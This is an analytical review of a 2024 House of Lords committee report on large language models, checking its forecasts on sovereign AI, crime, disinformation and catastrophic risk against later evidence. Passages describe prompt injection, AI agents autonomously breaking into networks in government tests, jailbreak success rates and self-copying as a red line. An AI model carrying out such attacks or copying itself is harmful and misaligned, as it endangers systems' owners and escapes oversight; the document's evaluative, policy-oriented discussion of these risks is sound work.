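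The committee wanted more accelerator schemes and better licensing and ownership terms for companies that grow out of university research (paragraph 94). The government had already accepted an independent review's recommendations on this and was asking universities to report on their terms by the end of 2024.

The most unusual proposal was a "sovereign" LLM, one that the government would control and run for public services. The committee considered three ways to get one:

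- Buying a commercial model would be quick and cheap, but the government would have little oversight of its safeguards or its handling of private data, and would depend on the supplier.
- Building one from scratch would give the most control. It would also be an expensive and risky research project of a kind that government does badly.
- Commissioning a developer to build a model to the government's standards, and then running it on secure government machines, was the middle course that the committee preferred (paragraphs 98 to 107).

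Departments could then use public data on health, geography or the environment to adapt smaller versions to their own work. The committee thought it was too early to use any LLM in high-stakes settings such as the legal system.

The committee took its cost estimates from Epoch, a research group that studies trends in AI. Epoch estimated that it would cost $300–600 million to build and maintain the infrastructure for an LLM, or $40–100 million to rent enough computing power to train one, if a provider would rent out that much (paragraph 102). Even renting might have cost most of AISI's first two years of funding. The rental figure also covers only training, and a government that wanted to stay near the front of the field would have to pay for training again every few years. The committee asked only for a feasibility study, which was sensible given how little it knew about the benefits.

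Camrose had seen advantages "in principle" in a sovereign LLM but wanted to wait for evidence. By April 2024 the government had decided against one for the time being. It said that the market was immature, that the infrastructure would be costly, and that a sovereign LLM was "not suitable, and indeed may not be feasible". It would instead work on improving open access models for its own use.

### What governments did next

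Labour won the general election in July 2024 and the following month shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects: £800 million for the Edinburgh machine and £500 million for expanding the AI Research Resource. Ministers said the Conservatives had promised the money without budgeting for it. The shelved projects accounted for more than four-fifths of the £1.5 billion in the April reply and included the largest item of new spending from the period of the alleged pivot.

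The government changed course again on 13 January 2025, when it published the AI Opportunities Action Plan and backed its 50 recommendations. The plan's goals included a twentyfold increase in the AI Research Resource by 2030 and a new unit to support "sovereign" AI. The plan was very close to the "more positive vision" the committee had asked for in paragraph 81. But Matt Clifford, the technology investor who wrote the plan, had helped to organise the Bletchley summit as the prime minister's representative, and he recommended that AISI should keep growing. In June 2025 ministers revived the Edinburgh supercomputer with up to £750 million, and the Bristol machine opened fully the next month.

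On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed AISI the AI Security Institute. It would concentrate on threats such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and a new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office. The work on crime was in line with the committee's call for faster action on existing kinds of abuse, but the emphasis on security went against its advice. The committee had thought AISI too focused on security and had asked for ethicists and social scientists. Kyle also said that deciding what counted as bias was not the institute's job.

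The sovereign AI unit became an investor, which is a very different role from commissioning a single LLM for the civil service. The UK Sovereign AI Fund's *Backing British AI Startups* describes a £500 million venture fund that buys stakes in young companies. The fund can also give each company up to a million hours on the specialised chips in public supercomputers. Companies that build new kinds of foundation model are eligible, but the page also states that the UK "does not need to build every model".

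More money followed in 2026. Computer Weekly's *Starmer announces sovereign compute strategy amid £1.1bn chip investment* (2026) reported a plan in June to support British start-ups with computing power. In November the fund joined a financing round of more than £500 million for Fractile, a British AI chip designer, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026). The Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and National Security Strategic Investment Fund backing British autonomous defence* (2026) records that the autumn Budget added £140 million to the fund.

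Parts of the industry still thought this was far too little. *UK tech execs call for £20 billion investment in sovereign AI* (Woollacott, 2026) reported an open letter in September warning that the UK risked losing resilience and influence. Even if the Budget money comes on top of the original £500 million, the fund has about 3% of the £20 billion the executives wanted. Almost three years after the committee's report, people in the industry still shared its fear of dependence on a few overseas firms.

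### Did the report cause any of this?

The report probably had very little effect on government policy. Several policies that look like responses to the committee were older than its report, including the extra money for computing, the doctoral centres and the reforms for university spin-outs. Tony Blair and William Hague had already argued for sovereign AI in February 2023, and it was part of the taskforce's original job. The election then brought in a different party, which had its own reasons to want growth, and its first major decision on computing was to cut the projects that the committee had welcomed.

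The Paris AI summit is a more obvious explanation for the renaming of AISI than a Lords report from a year earlier. The renaming came three days after the summit, where the American vice-president, JD Vance, attacked excessive caution about AI and the UK joined the United States in refusing to sign the closing declaration.

The committee's more distinctive proposals, which fewer other people were asking for, did worse than its common ones. If the committee had been the main influence, the distinctive proposals should have done best. Ministers turned down the proposal for a commissioned LLM in 2024, and the fund that came later backs private companies instead. AISI shifted towards security, although the committee wanted it to cover a wider range of issues. The policies that advanced, on computing and support for start-ups, already had many advocates in industry and the universities.

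## Near-term risks from crime, disinformation and bias

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee wanted ministers to pay more attention to harms that LLMs could cause within three years. It listed four security harms: cyber attacks, terrorism, synthetic child sexual abuse material and disinformation. In each case it expected LLMs to act first as a "force multiplier", helping people do more of what criminals and hostile states already did (paragraph 114). By December 2026, most of the evidence on crime fitted that description. The committee's estimate of severity is harder to defend, partly because of the scale it chose.

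### The force-multiplier finding and the risk table

The committee reached this finding because a model that can draft a convincing email for an office worker can also draft one for a fraudster, and the safeguards meant to prevent this were weak. It cited a *New Scientist* report that GPT-4, when asked in Zulu, had given advice it should have refused to give. The committee also recognised that LLMs could cause harm even when no criminal is involved, through malfunction, careless use, over-reliance or loss of control (paragraph 113), but its near-term security forecast is nearly all about misuse.

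The committee described severity using five levels from the government's 2023 National Risk Register, a public list of emergencies the UK might face.

| Level | Cost to the economy | Deaths | Casualties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Millions of pounds | 1–8 | 1–17 |
| Limited | Tens of millions | 9–40 | 18–80 |
| Moderate | Hundreds of millions | 41–200 | 81–400 |
| Significant | Billions | 201–1,000 | 400–2,000 |
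| Catastrophic | Tens of billions | Over 1,000 | Over 2,000 |

The committee gave the whole list of harms one "indicative" range, from minor to moderate, rather than rating each harm separately. That range runs from a single death to 200 and from £1 million to almost £1 billion. The committee also described a "reasonable worst case" for each harm but did not rate it, so readers cannot tell whether the worst cases are supposed to fall inside the range.

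A table that measures harm in deaths, injuries and money works well for a flood or a bomb, but it doesn't measure what a fake sexual image does to a child, or what happens to a country when many voters stop believing an election result. "Moderate" therefore means very little for two of the four harms. The committee did warn that its categories were approximate and that it was not repeating the National Security Risk Assessment, the government's fuller internal exercise (paragraph 111).

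### Cyber attacks

The committee expected LLMs to attract hostile states, organised criminals and people with little technical skill (paragraph 115). Models could help them write malicious code, phishing messages and fraudulent websites, or clone a voice to get past security checks. These uses make existing crimes easier, but the committee also listed prompt injection attacks, which were not possible before LLMs. In these attacks, someone feeds an LLM text that makes it ignore its safety rules, perhaps to extract private information.

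Even moderate gains for attackers could be expensive when their targets were badly prepared. The committee's example was WannaCry, which Hogarth had also cited. The attackers had no LLM, and the attack cost the NHS £92 million, which is only a "limited" economic impact on the committee's own scale. The Cyber Monitoring Centre estimates that the 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover cost the British economy about £1.9 billion, which would count as "significant". Although that figure isn't evidence about AI, it shows that a familiar kind of attack can do more than moderate damage, so the committee could not infer from a lack of novelty that the damage would be low.

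The committee's worst case was a higher rate of infection in critical public services or national infrastructure (paragraph 117). For a long time there was little sign of a surge in attacks of any kind. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported on 22 September that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates since June, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks.

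Two months later, on 24 November, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of the intelligence agency GCHQ that protects the UK from cyber attacks, published a post about criminals' use of "agentic offensive frameworks". These programs, designed for security testing, let an AI model carry out an attack step by step. Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, quotes the agency as finding "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, with effects ranging from outages to compromised systems. The NCSC gave no count, so the size of the rise is unclear.

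The agency's explanation is very close to the committee's. NCSC officials wrote that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The frameworks search more exhaustively than a person would, learn from failure immediately and cost little to run. Officials thought ordinary good practice could prevent nearly everything they had seen, which supports the committee's advice to scale up existing defences (paragraph 128). The attacks are also noisy, so they are fairly easy to detect, although the NCSC warned that later frameworks might be stealthier.

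But the way people carry out the attacks has changed more than the committee expected. It pictured LLMs mostly as assistants that would write an email or some code for a human attacker. Eric Loui of the security firm CrowdStrike described an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina in which the attacker named the target and asked the model to find a way in. According to Johnson, the agent found and exploited a well-known type of database weakness within 90 minutes. The committee had discussed semi-autonomous agents only under catastrophic risk (paragraph 133), and noted a government assessment that full automation of hacking was unlikely by 2025. In practice, criminals began handing over much of the work in ordinary attacks, using older and freely available models. (The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) concerns the much greater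 abilities of the most advanced models.)

The NCSC also expects something like the committee's worst case. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reported that the agency judged a ransomware attack on British critical infrastructure "highly likely" to involve AI-powered malware by 2028, soon after the committee's forecast period ends in February 2027. A single attack might not spread widely or do great damage, so the prediction does not establish how severe the harm will be.

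The committee warned that attackers could move first while defenders took time to catch up (paragraph 126). David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, made a similar argument in September 2026, saying that attackers could use AI more freely than defenders. The agency's annual review was more hopeful about the long run, because defenders own the systems under attack and can change them. Almost three years after the committee asked for faster action, the review announced £70 million for a centre that will use AI to look for weaknesses across the economy, and £60 million for the first phase of a national network of defensive AI agents.

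### Terrorism

Europol, the EU's police agency, had found that LLMs could be useful for terrorism and propaganda. The committee worried in particular that extremists could use them to produce propaganda and translate it into many languages automatically, and could ask them for instructions (paragraph 118). Its best concrete example involved LLaMA, a Meta model that leaked onto the message board 4chan. Users reportedly turned it into hate-speech chatbots within two weeks and evaded takedown notices. The leak illustrates how hard it is to recall a model, but producing hate speech is very different from carrying out an attack.

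The worst case was a rise in attacks "directly attributable" to propaganda from LLMs, or made possible by instructions from them. For comparison, the committee cited 93 deaths from terrorism in England and Wales between April 2003 and March 2021 (paragraph 119). That is about five a year, which would be "minor" on its scale. But the deaths were spread unevenly, and the London bombings of 7 July 2005 killed 52 people, more than half the total. The bombings would rate as "moderate" by deaths but "significant" by injuries, of which there were more than 700. An attack carried out without AI had therefore already exceeded the committee's range.

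The forecast is also hard to test. People who commit terrorist attacks have usually read and watched a lot of material, and investigators can rarely show that an attack would not have happened without one particular item. AI's role is clearest when attackers use it to look for instructions. In May 2025 a man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four other people. The FBI called it an act of terrorism, and prosecutors said he had used an AI chat application to research explosives. The case fits the idea of a force multiplier, since bombers found such information long before chatbots existed, but one attack in another country can't show whether terrorism has become more common.

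### Synthetic child sexual abuse material

In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material and works to have it removed, confirmed that offenders were already using image models to make realistic abuse images. They could download the software legally and run it offline "with no opportunity for detection" (paragraph 120). The committee expected that more abuse images would circulate, that offenders would have more opportunities to groom and coerce children, and that police would find it harder to identify real victims. AI images were still a small share of all abuse images, which appeared on a reported 255,000 webpages in a year. In the worst case, AI images would become so common that law enforcement could not cope (paragraph 121).

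The forecast of growth was right. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reported that the IWF identified 6,310 AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, against 4,512 in the whole of 2025. The headline's 40% compares six months with twelve; the monthly average was about 2.8 times that of 2025. Girls appeared in 98% of the images for which analysts recorded age and gender, and the IWF said some images showed children under two.

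These figures cover only what the IWF found and assessed, so they partly reflect how hard it looked and how many people reported images to it. They exclude anything an offender makes and keeps on a private computer. They also exclude video, which was growing noticeably according to InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of reporting by *The Guardian*. The true total is therefore probably much higher. The figures don't show whether it has overwhelmed the police, which would require evidence about their caseloads.

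The argument that AI makes existing crimes easier rather than creating new ones is least convincing for sexual images of children. Offenders could always edit photographs, but making a convincing fake once took skill. Now anyone with an ordinary picture of a child can make one. InternetUA reported that a service for children who want sexual images of themselves removed from the internet had received 420 reports in 2026 of images that the children believed to be fake or altered, compared with 397 in all of 2025. A child can now become a victim of this abuse without meeting or speaking to the offender, who may often be another child. A scale based on deaths, casualties and financial losses would not measure any of this harm.

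Since the committee reported, the UK has banned adapting a model to produce such material and distributing models made for the purpose. Developing one can lead to up to five years in prison. These offences cover the tools as well as the images, which makes sense because offenders can work offline, but they will do less about models that people have already downloaded.

### Disinformation

The committee expected LLMs to produce false text on a previously impractical scale. It also expected models that handle sound and pictures to produce deepfakes (realistic fakes of real people) that even experts would struggle to spot (paragraph 122). LLMs could also mislead people accidentally by hallucinating. The National Cyber Security Centre had judged that someone would "almost certainly" use LLMs to fabricate content before the next national vote. Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser,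 was "extremely worried" and wanted a public awareness campaign.

The committee also relied on Lyric Jain's estimate that material like that of Russia's 2016 campaign, which cost at least $10 million, could now be produced for $1,000. Jain added that models' safeguards stopped only 15% of prompts asking for disinformation (paragraph 124). AI text is of little use to a campaign unless people see it, and neither number measures how many people a campaign reaches or persuades.

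The general election of 4 July 2024 was the first big test of the committee's warnings about disinformation. The committee's worst case was foreign or domestic interference that damaged confidence in a national election and led to long-term disagreement about the result (paragraph 125). The Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security found 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes from the campaign, but no evidence that they had meaningfully affected the result. It also found that some voters had become unsure whether genuine material was real, and that deepfakes had encouraged online abuse of politicians.

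The NCSC was right that people would use AI to fabricate content, but the severe outcome did not follow. The election was a fairly weak test, because Labour won a majority of more than 170 seats and a few fakes were unlikely to change who governed. A close election might turn out differently. Counting viral items also misses private messages and posts that each reach only a few people.

Events later that month suggest that the committee may have put too much weight on how easy it is to make content. After a 17-year-old murdered three girls in a knife attack in Southport on 29 July, social media users spread a false name for the attacker and a false story that he was an asylum seeker, and riots followed in many towns. Anyone could have invented the story in a minute without an LLM. It spread because people were angry and frightened and had no confirmed facts, and better safeguards on AI models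 would have done little to prevent that.

### Bias and data protection

The committee treated bias and privacy as societal risks and gave them no severity level, because their effects depend so much on context (paragraph 112). An LLM learns from text that reflects existing prejudice and inequality, and may reproduce them when an employer uses it to sort job applications or a lender uses it to score customers (paragraph 157). In healthcare, a model that regularly misdiagnosed patients from minority groups could cause deaths. The committee cited the Post Office scandal, in which faulty accounting software led to the prosecution of hundreds of innocent sub-postmasters, as a warning about institutions that trust computers too much.

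This part of the report has less evidence than the part on crime. It mostly describes what could happen and gives no measured case of an LLM discriminating in Britain. Two of the five submissions behind its main list of examples came from the Society of Authors and the British Copyright Council, which know more about copyright than about hiring or medicine. The witnesses better explained why the problem would last. Adriano Koshiyama of the auditing firm Holistic AI said that companies had little commercial reason to put ethics first, and that many older systems with well-known biases were still in use. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face said that complex social issues were difficult, "and frankly impossible", to quantify or evaluate robustly.

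The committee asked AISI to develop "robust techniques" for identifying and reducing societal risks (paragraph 162), an ambitious request given Solaiman's evidence. A DSIT official had told members that the institute would examine such harms and work with ethicists. But after it was renamed in 2025, ministers no longer wanted it to judge what counted as bias. That left more of the work to regulators, whose resources varied greatly.

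The committee's main worry about data protection was that personal information is hard to remove from an LLM trained on it (paragraph 165). Arnav Joshi, a lawyer at Clifford Chance, did not think developers were widely breaking the law, but thought they might without better guardrails. The committee asked the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, to clarify whether people could seek redress after a developer had released a model trained on their data (paragraph 167). It also wanted NHS licences to protect patients' data if an overseas company bought the firm using it.

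### The government's reply and the risk register

The government agreed with much of this and mostly described work already under way. In the April 2024 response that Donelan sent to the committee, it promised a public consultation on a voluntary code for the cyber security of AI. The Home Office was working with industry on detection, watermarks for deepfakes and safer product design. The government also pointed out that data protection law already specified what contracts between organisations and their data processors must contain. This partly dealt with the NHS recommendation, but the government did not answer the question about redress for people whose data was already in a model.

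The committee had asked for a particular focus on disinformation before the coming elections. The government said that its Defending Democracy Taskforce was preparing for threats from AI, and that ministers and officials met social media companies regularly. It added that the Online Safety Act would "soon" make platforms legally responsible for removing illegal misinformation and disinformation. The general election took place eleven weeks after the government's reply, but the Act's duties on illegal content did not take effect until March 2025. Even if those duties had started earlier, the Act would have covered only part of the problem, because much misleading political content is legal.

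The committee's most useful request on near-term risk was probably for the government to publish a risk taxonomy and a risk register, preferably aligned with the National Security Risk Assessment (paragraph 129). It asked for these because it had found no publicly agreed framework for assessing AI risks and little shared terminology, which made it hard to judge how large the problems were or which should come first. It also wanted the register to include societal risks and the government to consult civil society about them.

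Donelan replied that DSIT's Central AI Risk Function, a team of policy officials, lawyers, economists and technical specialists, was already developing and running an AI Risk Register. The register covered immediate and catastrophic risks, including misuse and bias, and the team was working with the Cabinet Office to keep it consistent with the National Security Risk Assessment. The government also planned to consult on its risk framework that spring. But it did not promise to publish the register, which was the committee's main request.

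A detailed list of weaknesses would help attackers, which is a good reason to keep some of a register secret. But the government already publishes a less sensitive version of its internal risk assessment, the National Risk Register, and it could have done the same for AI. Without a public version, Parliament had no way to check whether ministers ranked fraud, abuse images and bias as highly as the committee thought they should.

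## Catastrophic risk, warning signs and the three-year forecast

In 2024, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee expected most of the harm over the next three years to come from familiar crimes. It concluded in paragraph 140 that catastrophic risks were "not likely within three years", though it could not rule them out as new models appeared and open access models spread. By early December 2026, no AI disaster on that scale was known to have happened in the UK, but several abilities that the committee had thought were missing now exist.

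The committee's definition of a catastrophe covers more events than its forecast does. Paragraph 130 defines a catastrophe as more than 1,000 deaths, 2,000 casualties "and/or" damage above £10 billion, so any one of these is enough. The conclusion is about events that cause both thousands of deaths and tens of billions in damage. A cyber attack that cost £15 billion and killed nobody would meet the definition, but readers cannot tell from the conclusion how likely the committee thought such an attack was.

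### Three routes to a catastrophe

The committee described three routes it found among the most plausible (paragraphs 132 to 134). In the first, a model helps somebody make and release a biological or chemical agent. Researchers had reported that chatbots could already help with some of the planning. The committee pointed out that an attacker would still need some expertise, the right materials and probably a sophisticated laboratory. The danger depends on how much of the difficulty is knowledge, which a model can supply, rather than practical skill.

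The cyber route to catastrophe involves agents, which are models that act on a computer with little supervision. The committee imagined them moving around the internet, breaking into systems, using payment services and improving themselves. Research at the time suggested that nobody had such a system, but developers were already working on its components.

An LLM could cause infrastructure to fail without any attacker being involved. A company might connect an LLM to a water, gas or electricity network, or a supplier might build one into software that the network uses. If the model then failed suddenly, engineers might struggle to repair it because they could not trace what had gone wrong.

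### Models that nobody can recall

These dangers are harder to control if the model is open access. Viscount Camrose, the AI minister, told the committee that he would be very much in favour of open models if he could freeze them as they were in 2023, but he was worried about the next generation.

Google DeepMind told the committee that people can get round any safeguards on an openly available model, and that the spread of its abilities is "irreversible". No central register records where released models came from, and many are on computers overseas. Irene Solaiman told a parliamentary hearing that Hugging Face can take a model's weights off its platform. This stops new downloads from that site but doesn't remove the copies people already have.

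Adapting a model is also cheap. In paragraph 143 the committee noted that some open models took six hours and a few hundred dollars to train. Its example, Koala, was a customised version of Meta's LLaMA, so those figures cover only the last and cheapest stage of training. The expensive stage needs to happen only once, and then anyone with the weights can build on the model.

Closed models can leak too, through hacking, espionage or a disgruntled employee (paragraph 147). The committee thought a ban on open models would be disproportionate and probably ineffective. It asked AISI to find ways of identifying and tracking models after release, to standardise their documentation, and to review when it was safe to publish weights, code and training data. The tracking request was ambitious, because research on identifying marks was at an early stage and criminals would want to remove them.

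In its April 2024 reply to Stowell, the government promised that any measures on highly capable open models would be "nuanced, targeted" and do as little harm as possible to useful open-source work. It did not say in that part of the reply how capable a model would have to be before publishing it became too dangerous.

### The evidence behind "not likely"

The committee based its forecast on the answers to two oral questions and on five written submissions. In paragraph 131 it called catastrophes "less likely" within three years, but changed this to "not likely" in the conclusion. Its footnote gives no page numbers for the submissions, and the oral answers are about a different subject.

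At the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's session on 19 September 2023, Baroness Stowell asked whether LLMs presented a "limited" or an "existential" risk. Phil Blunsom of Cohere put them in the limited group, taking existential risk to mean human extinction and limited risk to mean anything less. By that definition, a disaster that killed 10,000 people in Britain would be a limited risk, so his answer is not evidence that such a disaster was unlikely.

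Stuart Russell did not completely disagree about the models of the day, but he thought they were part of what was needed to build superintelligent systems. He said some of his colleagues believed there might be as little as five years to work out what to do. He was more conservative, though he could not say for certain that it would take more than 20 years. Neither man was asked for the odds of a catastrophe within three years, and neither gave any.

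The remaining evidence is the written submissions from the Royal Academy of Engineering, DSIT, Microsoft, OpenAI, and Google with Google DeepMind. Blunsom's company also sells LLMs. The committee warned about officials who rely on a narrow pool of private expertise (paragraph 43), yet it took a reassuring judgement about LLMs largely from people who make them. It should have disclosed this reliance in the main text.

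Developers also had reasons to stress danger. Some critics told the committee that large AI companies were using speculative risks to win rules that would keep out competitors. Microsoft and Google argued that powerful open models needed more guardrails, which would have mainly burdened their rivals. But a company that told ministers a catastrophe was unlikely was probably not trying to frighten them into regulating.

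But the two incentives are compatible, because a large developer gains if ministers believe that its current products are safe and that future open models may not be, which is close to what the committee concluded. Three of the five submissions therefore add little independent support for the forecast, though it may still be right. DSIT's evidence is probably stronger on this point, since the department had just organised a summit on these dangers and had no obvious reason to play them down.

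The committee also gave no probability. It used the National Risk Register's five levels of impact but not its five levels of likelihood, which run from below 0.2% to above 25%. "Not likely" could also describe a pandemic, which the 2023 register gave a 5% to 25% chance and which governments still spend heavily on preparing for. Without a number, ministers could not tell whether the committee meant a remote possibility or one of the most serious risks the country faced.

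### The "intelligence blind spot"

The committee was more worried that there was no way to see a catastrophe coming. In the Communications and Digital Committee's transcript for 28 November 2023, Baroness Fraser asked whether the UK had credible warning indicators for AI, as it does for pandemics. Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, said it could not have them yet. She could set out in detail what would have to happen for a single case of swine flu to become a pandemic, but for AI nobody had "an engineer's description between here and the catastrophic risk". She expected AISI to supply one through reproducible experiments, which she said were not yet a tradition in this field.

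The committee called this an "intelligence blind spot" (paragraph 141) and said there was "no cause for panic", but the blind spot also weakens the committee's own forecast. Someone who does not know the steps that lead to a disaster cannot know how many of them have already happened. The committee could still point to practical barriers, such as the need for a laboratory, and to the lack of any precedent. Those were decent reasons to think a catastrophe unlikely in early 2024, but much weaker reasons to think it would still be unlikely in early 2027.

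Some indicators did exist when the committee reported. Anthropic had published its first thresholds for dangerous abilities in September 2023, and OpenAI followed in December. The committee's statement in the executive summary that there were no *agreed* indicators is therefore more accurate than its statement in paragraph 141 that there were none.

John McDermid of the University of York said that spotting a fault matters as much as predicting one. He had investigated the 2014 failure of the UK's air traffic control system. Its designers found the bug in 45 minutes because they had built the software so that people could analyse it. If they had just switched it back on, it would have failed in the same way. McDermid called this kind of diagnosis "a huge research issue" for LLMs and said he did not know how to do it.

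McDermid also thought that testing a model before release was necessary but nowhere near enough, because the model's possible behaviour was too complex. Most of the unsafe systems he had seen were bad from the concept stage. Aircraft designers make sure that no single fault is dangerous by having different components do the same job and comparing the results. He thought developers could do something similar with AI, but few people had explored it.

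Russell argued for making safe AI instead of trying to make AI safe afterwards. He pointed to nuclear regulators, which refuse permission unless a company can show that its design will almost never fail. He doubted that any LLM developer could guarantee even that its system would not copy itself. He added that software is worse than aircraft in one respect. If seagulls fly into an engine and cause a crash, other seagulls don't start doing the same, but once one person finds a way to misuse a model, others can repeat it.

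Russell also suggested that a model should fail its tests if it copied itself, broke into another computer system, disclosed national secrets or advised terrorists on biological weapons, and that its developer should have to recall it if it did any of these after release. These red lines were close to a list of warning indicators. However, a recall would work only for a closed model.

### What AISI and the developers have published

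The committee asked AISI to publish, "as an immediate priority", an assessment of the engineering pathways to catastrophe and the warning signs along them (paragraph 142). It then wanted AISI to plan safeguards that could work on a large scale and suggest how to encourage developers to build systems that were safe by design.

AISI has mostly published tests. In April 2025 it released RepliBench, which separately measures the skills involved in self-copying, one of Russell's red lines. Developers have written most of the thresholds. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish the levels of risk they would consider intolerable. Warning indicators are therefore much better developed than in 2023, but they differ between companies, and each company generally decides whether its own model has reached one.

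One of these indicators became important in August 2026, when OpenAI said in a post that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached its "Critical" threshold for hacking. A model reaches that threshold if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. The same post mentions an exploit of systems belonging to the company Hugging Face, in which Astra was not involved.

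Irregular, an outside security firm, judged in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

AISI then tested the model on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that the network's designers did not deliberately include a way to break in. On 1 December, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that both models had broken into the network without human help in every run they completed. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, never broke into the network.

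AISI said the results showed that hacking ability had advanced rapidly since April, when a model first completed AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended network. Shanklin (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, reports that AISI had expected its new test to last "for a lot longer". Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the newer model succeeded in all 12 of its runs.

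Successful attacks typically took longer than five hours, though. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The median cost fell by about 60%.

Zorz also lists reasons for caution. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, the network had automatic protection but no security team watching it, and a router fault let the models reach protected services more easily than AISI intended. The missing security team may matter most, because Irregular found that Astra succeeded in only 52% of its challenges on avoiding detection, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol. On the other hand, AISI thought a bigger budget or a human guiding the model might produce even better results.

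AISI has also tested whether models can attack infrastructure. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reported earlier in 2026 that a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 tries. The committee's infrastructure scenario was an accident inside a model that operators relied on, and a hacking test can't measure the chance of such an accident.

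OpenAI released Astra with extra safeguards. In September it reported that the model refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into helping with forbidden hacking, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, somebody who tried ten times would probably succeed at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI also monitors risky accounts, so the true chance may be much lower. But this is still largely the approach that Russell criticised, in which the model has the dangerous ability and the developer tries to stop people from using it.

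### The evidence on biology

The evidence on biological weapons is more mixed. Anthropic uses a lower threshold for help with known chemical or biological weapons and a higher one for help with new ones. In *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), Anthropic treated that model as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that the more powerful Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), but doubted that such tests would predict a sudden jump in ability. McLean's missing description is still a problem, because a tester who does not know which step is hardest may measure the wrong one.

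The best direct evidence on practical skill is reassuring but already dated. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (February 2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with or without help from AI models. The help made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks, which supports the committee's view that knowledge alone is not enough. But only about 5% of those with AI help and 7% of those without it finished, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. It also tested mid-2025 models on people with little training, and the most worrying users may be those who already have laboratory experience.

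### How the capability forecasts turned out

The report's judgement about catastrophic risk was based on forecasts of what models would be able to do by early 2027. Most were right about the direction of change, but several underestimated its size.

| Forecast | Paragraph | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The most advanced models could cost $600 million to $3 billion to develop | 17 | Probably right, though developers rarely publish the figure |
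| Open access models spread but do not outclass the best closed ones | 20 | Right; the best open models are some months behind |
| Models that struggle with multi-step tasks are likely to improve | 22 | Right, but the improvement was much larger than the wording suggested |
| An unexpected leap in ability is a "realistic possibility" | 24 | Happened, at least in hacking tests |
| AI may automate some of the work of building AI | 25 | Right, and already a large share at one leading developer |
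| Developers run out of high-quality public data | 26 | Uncertain, but progress did not stop |
| Agents capable of advanced attacks do not exist yet, but could arrive suddenly | 133 | Right to leave this open; models can now carry out such attacks in tests |

Epoch supplied the forecasts on both cost and data. It later estimated that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, had cost about $490 million to train, already near the bottom of the forecast range. In 2024 it also revised its estimate of when developers would use up public text to between 2026 and 2032.

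The largest surprise was probably how long models can now work unaided. In 2023 Russell thought long-term planning in the real world was the biggest missing capability, and said that researchers did not really know how to build it. Finding a way through a network over 15 hours is a much narrower task than planning in the real world, but it still requires a model to pursue a goal, recover from failures and change its approach.

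As for AI building AI, Anthropic estimated in a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. The estimates are rough because they rely on ratings from Anthropic's own models, but even half that increase would be far more than "some automation".

The forecast about open models was correct, but it is less reassuring than it seems, because a model can be dangerous even when better ones exist. If open models stay only months behind, one with abilities like GPT-6.2 Astra's could be available to download in 2027, and nobody could recall it or ensure that its safeguards stayed on.

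### What three quiet years can prove

If no catastrophe happens before the forecast period ends in February 2027, the forecast will have come true, but that would be weak evidence that the risk was low. Suppose one person had put the chance of a catastrophe over the three years at 1% and another had put it at 20%. Three years without a catastrophe would not much surprise either of them, because the first gave that outcome a 99% chance and the second 80%. A reader who initially found the two estimates equally believable should then favour the first by only about 55 to 45.

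Precautions make the record harder to interpret. Developers trained their models to refuse dangerous requests and watched for misuse, partly in response to warnings about catastrophe. If those measures worked, the years without a catastrophe reflect the precautions more than the danger there would have been without them.

The tests of 2026 are better evidence about catastrophic risk than the absence of a disaster. Laboratory work still seems to be a real barrier for novices, but the barrier to autonomous hacking has fallen quickly. The committee said two developments might change its judgement: clearer evidence of what the next generation of models could do, and wider use of open access models. Both have now happened, so its judgement of "not likely within three years" should not be extended to 2029 without a new assessment.

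## Existential risk and the answer of safety researchers

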